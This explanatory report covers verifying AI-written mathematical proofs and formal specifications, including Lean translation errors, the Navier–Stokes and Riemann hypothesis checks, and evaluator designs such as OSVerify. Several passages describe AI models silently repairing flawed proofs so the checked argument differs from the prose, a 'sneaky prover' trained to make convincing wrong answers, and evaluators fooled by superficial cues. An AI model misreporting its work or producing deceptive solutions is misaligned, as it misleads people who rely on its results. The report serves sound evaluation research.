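
Version C lets x depend on y, so choosing x = y proves it. Its conclusion holds even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the function has no largest value.

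Version B is less likely to mislead anyone in the end because it has no valid proof, and an AI prover's repeated failures give people a reason to recheck the statement. Version C is more dangerous because a prover can quickly prove it and appear to have proved the extreme value theorem, without having proved anything useful.

The original sentence was "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." It omits the condition that the set is nonempty, so version B is the most literal translation. Mathematicians assume this condition without thinking about it, and a faithful translation has to include it.

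In a pilot study of statements from graduate-level analysis, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of an AI system's translations changed the meaning. They don't name the system, so the figure is weak evidence about any particular model.

They also planted such changes in correct Lean statements to test ways of detecting them. With each method set to reject about 3% of faithful statements, a judge model detected 63.3% of the altered ones. Their own method, which examines what a statement implies and what implies it, detected 89.6%. If 19% of translations were altered, about 8% of those that passed the judge model would be wrong, compared with about 2% for their method.

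Their definition of faithfulness has a flaw, though. It treats two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove that each implies the other. But a proved theorem follows from any assumption, so any two proved theorems imply each other, and version C would count as faithful to version A. In practice the method can still distinguish them, because Lean gets only 30 seconds per implication and C is much easier to prove.

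### How often translations go wrong

The error rate depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. A GPT-5.2 agent that could read Lean's error messages and try again produced valid Lean code for 87.2% of them, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful translations.

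Three human reviewers then examined the 67 valid Lean translations that the judges had rejected. By majority vote, they found 54 wrong, which is 24% of all the statements. Lean's error messages helped the agent write valid code, but nearly half of the extra valid translations failed the judges' test of meaning.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better. A review of 54 of their translations that the judge had rejected found only 4 real errors, and the other rejections were mostly the judge's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did the review, so Claude Opus 5.5 was partly grading its own work. The review didn't cover accepted translations, a few of which may be wrong.

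People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the statements of the main results of 50 recent papers from a leading journal into Lean. They wrote each translation by hand and reviewed it in depth. When they then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for remaining errors, the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%). The team corrected these before releasing the collection, and nobody had reported any more by October 2026.

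The models also found that seven of the original papers omit an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the printed theorem is false. One paper bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ but doesn't require ℓ to be at least 2. When ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0, so the bound fails. A word-for-word translation of such a theorem would accurately reproduce a statement the authors didn't intend.

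Browning and colleagues also report 511 merged corrections to Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, or about one correction for every seven statements. The true error rate could be lower, because some statements may have needed several corrections, or higher, because some errors may remain.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that Lean evaluates 2 ÷ 0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0 too. The safe-looking claim "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, for example when a is 2 and b is 3. In 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems, their automatic checks proved 398 defects. These included false statements and theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, from which any conclusion follows. The versions overlap, so one defect may count several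 times.

A completed proof is some evidence that a formal statement is faithful, because it rules out errors like version B's. Suppose 78 of 100 formal statements are faithful, 11 are false by accident, and 11 are true but weaker than intended. A prover that could prove every true statement would prove 89 of them. Of those 89, 11 (12%) would be unfaithful, compared with 22% of the original 100.

### A true theorem with a wrong proof

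A formal proof can also establish exactly the right theorem while the prose proof beside it is wrong. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The paper's deliberately faulty prose proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative.

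At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals (−1) × 1² = −1, so the factorisation is wrong. The claim about the factors is wrong too, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative in this range, so the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only the prose and the successful check could easily conclude that the prose was right.

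The usual way of formalising proofs with AI encourages such repairs. The model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and any valid proof of the theorem counts. If a step in the prose is false, the model can't translate it into a valid step, so it has to complete the proof another way.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, which settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The next day, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the Lean code differs from OpenAI's paper.

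One concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about undoing a derivative. Let N be the derivative in a certain fixed direction, and N⁻¹ the operation that undoes it. Let ‖G‖ᵣ be the largest size that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For a function F, the two versions are:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The paper's bound uses four more derivatives of F than it controls in the result, and the Lean bound uses five more. The Lean bound is weaker because a function can have small derivatives up to one order and a very large derivative at the next.

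Both numbers come from splitting F into waves. For a wave with frequency k, undoing the derivative can multiply its size by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F limits the wave's original size to about 1 ÷ |k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so its contribution to the result is at most about

|k| × |k|ᵐ ÷ |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1 ÷ |k|³

F varies in two directions, so the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r. Each contributes about 1/r³, so together they contribute about 1/r², and adding this up over all r gives a finite number. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, which makes the contributions shrink faster than necessary. So the paper's bound looks right, but Lean has checked only the weaker one.

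A bound involving pressure also differs. The Lean version includes an additional quantity that measures how sharply the velocity varies, and its proof uses a different argument.

Neither difference casts doubt on the main theorem, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, and a checked theorem is true whether or not the paper's prose matches the formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, but they argue that the paper's own reasoning still needs ordinary peer review. Readers can rely on the theorem if its formal statement matches the intended claim, but the four-derivative bound still needs a separate check.

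They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a careful translation of an ordinary paper will go wrong.

Some of OpenAI's other Lean files don't contain the main theorem. According to Xena, this is true of about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered every main theorem.

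### Checking the prose itself

To check a prose proof with Lean, someone has to translate each step separately. Suppose a proof argues that *a* implies *b* and *b* implies *c*. A formal proof that *a* implies *c* may avoid *b*, in which case it tests neither step. In the polynomial example, Lean could not have proved the first step, that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)².

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works this way. It divides a proof into small steps, picks out the suspicious ones and translates them into Lean. It counts Lean's result as evidence only if the translation seems faithful. On proofs for 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly found no error, 81.43% of the time, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4, the model it runs on, judged the proofs directly. The system was still wrong on almost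 a fifth of the proofs.

Silent repairs are especially unhelpful to students who want to know whether their own reasoning is right. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a tool that shows students how it interpreted each step, so they can notice when it has checked something they didn't mean.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which fits in two lines. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s:

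if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The negative even numbers are the known "trivial" zeros. The usual zeta function is undefined at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value at every input, so the statement excludes 1.

A mathematician can compare this with a textbook in a minute, but must also trust Mathlib's definition of ζ. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how that part of the library was developed. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the functions involved had been defined wrongly.

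The day after the release, having answered four questions, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
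| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared its theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

The third question matters because 17 million lines of code could easily contain a redefined term. A theorem could be named "Riemann hypothesis" but use a different zeta function. The separate file contained only the statement and Mathlib's definitions, so nothing in the new code could change the statement's meaning.

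Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded many of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent checker nanoda accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes, and Breitner's con-leche accepted it in just over 3 minutes. Older copies of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one feature of the proof, which Sutherland did not count as a rejection.

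Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know the theorem is true. But the check doesn't explain the proof, and the two communities looked to mathematicians to help explain its new ideas.

Other theorems need much longer statements. Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved, because an accidental error in such a precise list would probably have made the theorem false.

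### Software

A proof about a program also depends on a *specification*, a statement of what the program should do, which people have to read. The checker confirms that the program does this on every input the specification covers. For the bill-splitting function, the specification might be that the shares always add up to the total. That would rule out the missing cent but, like a test of the sum, would still let one person pay for everybody.

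The specification also needs to require at least one person. With nobody to pay, the shares add up to 0, so no program could split 1,000 cents correctly. Version B of the extreme value theorem has the same kind of omission.

An AI system converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1,024 megabytes returns the original. A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so the proof doesn't establish that the library makes anything smaller. The proof also applies only to the Lean version, not to the original C code.

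Amazon's cloud business, AWS, deals with a similar gap in Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, AWS proves security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then uses differential testing to compare the model with the code its customers use. The proofs cover every possible input to the model, but the tests compare the model with the real code on only some inputs, so they might miss a difference between the two.

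*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied formal proof to 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. For a library for RISC-V chips, the specification covered single-threaded test programs built from the library, and the proof established that no input up to a set size could make them crash with a memory error.

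That rules out a serious class of flaws for far more inputs than anyone could test. But it doesn't cover larger inputs, programs with several threads, or programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't. It also doesn't prove that the library's answers are right. The flaw in Django's username check, for example, caused no memory error, so a proof of memory safety would not have exposed it.

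## How should an evaluation be designed to catch structural errors?

Most images, videos, programs and research proofs have no formal specification, so people have to judge them using fallible methods. An evaluation's design affects how often those methods lead to mistakes and whether anyone notices.

### Known errors and correct controls

The most direct way to test an evaluator is to give it outputs with planted errors, such as the TROJAN study's altered olympiad proofs or Morita and colleagues' mirrored shadows. Mixing in correct outputs as controls prevents an evaluator from doing well by rejecting everything.

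A badly designed test lets an evaluator score well without checking the reasoning. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) showed this on a large collection of AI-written proofs that people had marked right or wrong. They wrote a simple rule that called a proof right only if it contained three hyphens in a row and the problem didn't mention a triangle. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used hyphens to separate sections.

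Mahdavi and colleagues responded by adding a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers for each problem. Planted errors can balance a test more closely. If every wrong proof is a copy of a correct one with a single step changed, both have the same problem, author and layout. The triangle rule would then classify both the same way and score exactly 50%. But models may make different mistakes from the ones people plant, so a good test also needs some errors that models made themselves.

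The controls, meaning the solutions labelled correct, need checking too. Hard2Verify is a benchmark of 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, of which experts had labelled 42 correct. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-examined those 42 in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* and found that five were wrong. One of the five claimed that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. But if one rectangle fills the top half and two sit side by side below it, no three share a corner, yet the cut between the lower two stops halfway. Under the original label, a judge that rejected the solution for this error would have been penalised for a false rejection.

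Small tests also leave much uncertainty. An evaluator that catches all of 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of such errors in general, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 5% takes about 59 planted errors with no misses. Measuring false rejections as precisely takes a similar number of controls.

### Asking about specific errors

An evaluator who gives an overall score has to find the errors and decide how much they matter at the same time. The image judges in Khan and colleagues' study sometimes gave reasons that described a fault in the image but didn't lower the score. Designers can avoid this by having the evaluator answer questions about specific errors first, then calculating the verdict from the answers.

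OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues introduced in October 2026, does this for proofs. Its error proposer looks for possible errors, and its error validator checks whether each one is real and serious.

1. A language model splits the solution in two at a suitable point, then splits each half again unless it is already too small. Including the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
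2. The proposer receives the problem, the full solution and one piece to concentrate on. It lists possible errors in that piece. For each, it has to quote the passage, explain why it fails and explain how the failure damages the conclusion.
3. The validator receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
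4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

For example, the tempting proof about 100 people at a conference assumed that anyone on the first list must know someone on the second. The proposer might object that a person could know only one other, and also that the proof never specifies whether the lists overlap. If the first objection gets 14 of the 16 validator votes for being substantial and the second gets none, the score is 14/16, or 0.875. The second objection is harmless and doesn't affect the score.

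Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the score is the share of votes to reject. They set each method's threshold to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected when running on gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model. In the last column, the validator had extra training on labelled errors.

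| Benchmark | Valid and invalid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (a university competition) | 50 and 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 37 and 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof problems | 35 and 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The Putnam100 figures may overstate performance. All of the benchmark's valid solutions are official ones from the competition's archive, while AI models wrote all the invalid ones, so style could help a judge tell them apart. The validator was also trained partly on official Putnam solutions, which may be one reason it helped so much on Putnam100 and not at all on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote every solution. Nie and colleagues instead attribute the Hard2Verify result to the proposer, which never suggested the errors in most of the invalid solutions that still passed, so a better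 validator couldn't help.

Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the same solutions they tested on, which an ordinary user can't do. As a check, they set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming for at most 5% false rejections. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. They ran no such check for the First Proof problems, where the 5% limit allows only one false rejection among 35 valid solutions.

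OSVerify takes considerable extra computation, using about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, nearly half of them for validation. Its advantage over voting remains when both use the same number of tokens. With about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of invalid solutions, while voting rejected 41.4%.

### How many solutions an expert has to read

When valid solutions are rare, an evaluator's main practical benefit is saving experts from reading invalid ones. Nie and colleagues express this as the number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one that the evaluator keeps:

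readings per valid solution = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ (p(1 − FNR))

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid, TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of invalid solutions the evaluator rejects, and FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of valid solutions it rejects. The 1 is the valid solution itself, and the rest is the number of invalid solutions that pass for each valid one.

Suppose 10 of 100 solutions are valid and the evaluator rejects 5% of valid ones. On average, it passes 9.5 valid solutions. If it also passes 42% of invalid solutions, OSVerify's rate on the First Proof problems, it passes 37.8 of the 90 invalid ones. An expert then reads 47.3 solutions to find 9.5 valid ones, or about 5.0 solutions for each valid one. At voting's rate of passing invalid solutions, the expert reads about 7.1 for each valid one.

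| Share of solutions that are valid | No evaluator | Voting | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 100.0 | 67.8 | 44.8 |

These figures assume that the rejection rates stay the same as the problems get harder, which they may not. Even with OSVerify, about 80% of the solutions that pass are wrong when only 10% of the solutions checked are valid. OSVerify is useful for deciding which solutions to read, but passing it is weak evidence that a proof is right.

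The formula also can't replace separate figures for false acceptances and false rejections. When 10% of solutions are valid, an evaluator that rejects 90% of the invalid ones and half of the valid ones would require only 2.8 readings per valid solution. That looks better than OSVerify's 5.0, even though the evaluator rejects half of the valid solutions.

Small changes in the instructions can lead a judge to make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, a trade-off that a single accuracy figure would hide. Mahdavi and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the same competition proofs with different prompts. With a general prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but 82% of the proofs it accepted were wrong. With a stricter prompt designed for proofs, it accepted 87% of the correct ones, and 42% of those it accepted were wrong.

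It also helps to describe the evaluator's mistakes in words, because the meaning of "false negative" depends on which case a study treats as positive. Nie and colleagues treat a valid solution as positive, so a false negative is a valid solution that the evaluator rejects. Some other studies of proof checking treat an error as positive, so a false negative is an error that the evaluator misses.

### Why more votes stop helping

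Repeated votes measure a judge's opinion more precisely, but they don't make it more accurate. Suppose a model would reject a valid proof 40% of the time because its style is unusual, and an invalid one 30% of the time because its mistake is subtle. With enough votes, the measured rejection rates settle at 40% and 30%, so any threshold that accepts the valid proof also accepts the invalid one.

This matches Nie and colleagues' finding that raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the share of invalid First Proof solutions that voting rejected at 35.6%, and slightly lowered the rejection rate on Putnam100, from 41.4% to 39.7%. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 AI-written proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven, and neither taking a majority of five votes nor providing a reference solution fixed this. In a separate test,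 averaging the scores of different judge models usually did no better than using the best judge alone.

A proof of the Manin constant conjecture is one example. The conjecture, which had been open for over 50 years, says that a certain number attached to elliptic curves over the rational numbers is always 1 or −1. In *On the Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) describe proving it with AI systems. Their draft passed all 12 checks they ran with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found a false claim that affected three places in the draft.

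The claim was that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the *p*-adic numbers, which include the rationals and many other numbers. OSVerify suggested a repair, and the theorem still held. A second run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing more.

If the 12 checks had been independent, each with a 50% chance of finding the error, they would all have missed it about once in 4,000 cases. So either each check had a poor chance of finding it, probably below 22%, or the checks shared a blind spot. If they shared a blind spot, more checks of the same kind would not have helped.

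*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports a similar case involving an AI-assisted proof that two important bases in representation theory coincide. OSVerify found a major error in a draft that had already passed one AI review. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Both cases come from people who helped develop OSVerify and naturally present its successes, so the cases can't show how often it finds errors that other reviews miss.

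In the benchmark tests, OSVerify used the same model to propose errors and validate them, so its advantage doesn't depend on using several models. The difference was that the model judged individual proposed errors instead of whole solutions. On the First Proof problems, gpt-oss-120b gave an invalid solution a higher rejection score than a valid one 68% of the time, but it scored a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. GPT-6 Astra decided which errors were substantial, so the 90% figure partly measures agreement between models.

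Using one model for both jobs is still risky, because a model that doesn't understand why a step is wrong may fail to propose the error, or may propose it and then dismiss it. A checker that doesn't rely on a model's judgment, such as a differential test for code or a paired-object test for video, is less likely to make the same mistake.

### Restating a proof in blocks

Another approach is to make the proof itself easier to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as a set of blocks in ordinary language. Each block states its premises, its conclusion, the argument that connects them, and any other blocks it relies on. A block may not rely on itself, either directly or through other blocks, because that would make the proof circular.

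The model can then check each block separately, assuming that the blocks it relies on are correct, because those blocks get their own checks. Finally, a model called the calibrator reads all the objections and decides which ones matter, based on how strict the user wants to be. For example, a journal might want to catch every small slip, while a training reward might be based only on fatal errors.

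One solution to an olympiad problem shows why this helps. The solution proved early on that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In the original solution, the two statements were far apart. In the rewritten version, the earlier result was listed among the lemma's premises, and the checker noticed that it was too weak.

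Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the model judged the original proof directly, a difference of only about three errors. In both cases, about three-quarters of the objections matched a referee's. Only three of the proofs were correct, far too few to measure false rejections. Even a method that passed all three could wrongly reject up to 63% of correct proofs, at 95% confidence.

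A larger test used 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. Pseudo-formalization again found more errors than direct judging and raised fewer false alarms. But even with eight runs per paper, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors, because authors report only the mistakes they know about.

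The rewriting can also go wrong, because a model may repair a faulty step while restating it, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial proof in Lean, or introduce an error of its own. In Barkallah and colleagues' method, a model can compare the rewrite with the original and correct any differences. On Hard2Verify, leaving out this comparison made the results worse, though still better than judging the original directly.

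Breaking a proof into parts isn't enough by itself. Mahdavi and colleagues had a model judge each step of a proof and rejected the proof if any step failed. This let fewer wrong proofs through, but it rejected so many correct ones that overall accuracy fell. A long proof gives a judge many chances to raise a false objection. OSVerify's validator and the calibrator in pseudo-formalization deal with this by reviewing objections before rejecting anything.

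The two methods can also be combined. Nie and colleagues used pseudo-formalization to find possible errors and OSVerify's validator to check them. This combination rejected 94.4% of the invalid solutions in Hard2Verify with at most 5% false rejections, while OSVerify alone rejected 84.7%.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to play two roles against a smaller model, the verifier. The "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

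Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training against a fixed evaluator can make wrong answers more convincing. In a prover-verifier game, the sneaky prover is trained to produce convincing wrong answers, and the verifier is trained to reject them. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover, and nobody can write a wrong solution that it accepts.

Kirchner and colleagues also had people check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The same process also trains a model to mislead people, so developers have to make sure that users get the model only in its helpful role.

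Making solutions clearer reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. Their model answered 60% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

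| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee warn that separating the two jobs may not explain the whole gap between the last two rows, because the model in their version of the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its proof. Their results with Llama 2, a model from 2023, show that the accuracy loss is avoidable in this setting, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

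Both experiments also count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, so the verifier isn't directly trained to reject false steps. For proofs, which are judged by their steps, the game would need a reward that checks those steps.

### When an evaluator has no verdict

When an evaluator fails to reach a verdict, recording this as a rejection can ruin an evaluation without anyone noticing. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system that searches for proofs of an open problem about error-correcting codes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review each attempt presented as complete, and all three have to approve it. In three long runs, the system approved none of the 12 attempts that reached this stage.

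Ten of the 36 reviews contained no judgment of the mathematics. In eight, Claude's response contained nothing the program could read, and in the other two, the connection to the model returned an error. The program stored all ten as "not approved", just as it would if a reviewer had found a mistake. Since approval had to be unanimous, 10 of the 12 attempts could not have passed even if they had been perfect.

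Blocking a proof when a reviewer fails is sensible, because otherwise a software fault could let it through unchecked. The mistake was to record the failure as a rejection instead of reporting it and running the review again. A known correct proof, sent through the same system as a control, would probably have exposed the fault within a few tries.

The disagreement between reviewers was also useful. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, describing one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert has examined those attempts, so it isn't certain that Gemini was wrong, but a disputed proof of an open problem needs a closer look before anyone announces it.

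The rejections caused another problem. The system collected useful lemmas from both proofs and reviews, and 24 of the 93 lemmas it added came from reviews of rejected attempts. One reviewer had pointed out that a calculation gave 4/9, not 5/8. The system saved this correction as a general fact, without the faulty assumption behind the calculation. About 12% of the answers the library later gave to the provers cited at least one lemma of this kind. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this led to worse proofs.

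A better record lists "correct", "wrong" and "undecided" separately. Sutherland's record of the Riemann hypothesis checks and PhyRubric's "not shown" label for videos make this kind of distinction.

Human and AI evaluators also need an incentive to mark a case undecided when they can't judge it. Wrong judgments could receive negative scores, as wrong answers did for the systems writing proofs in First Proof's third batch. But too generous a reward for abstaining would encourage evaluators to avoid every hard case, so the number of undecided cases has to be reported with the accuracy. An evaluator that judges 60 of 100 proofs and gets 57 right is 95% accurate on those, but an expert still has to read the other 40.
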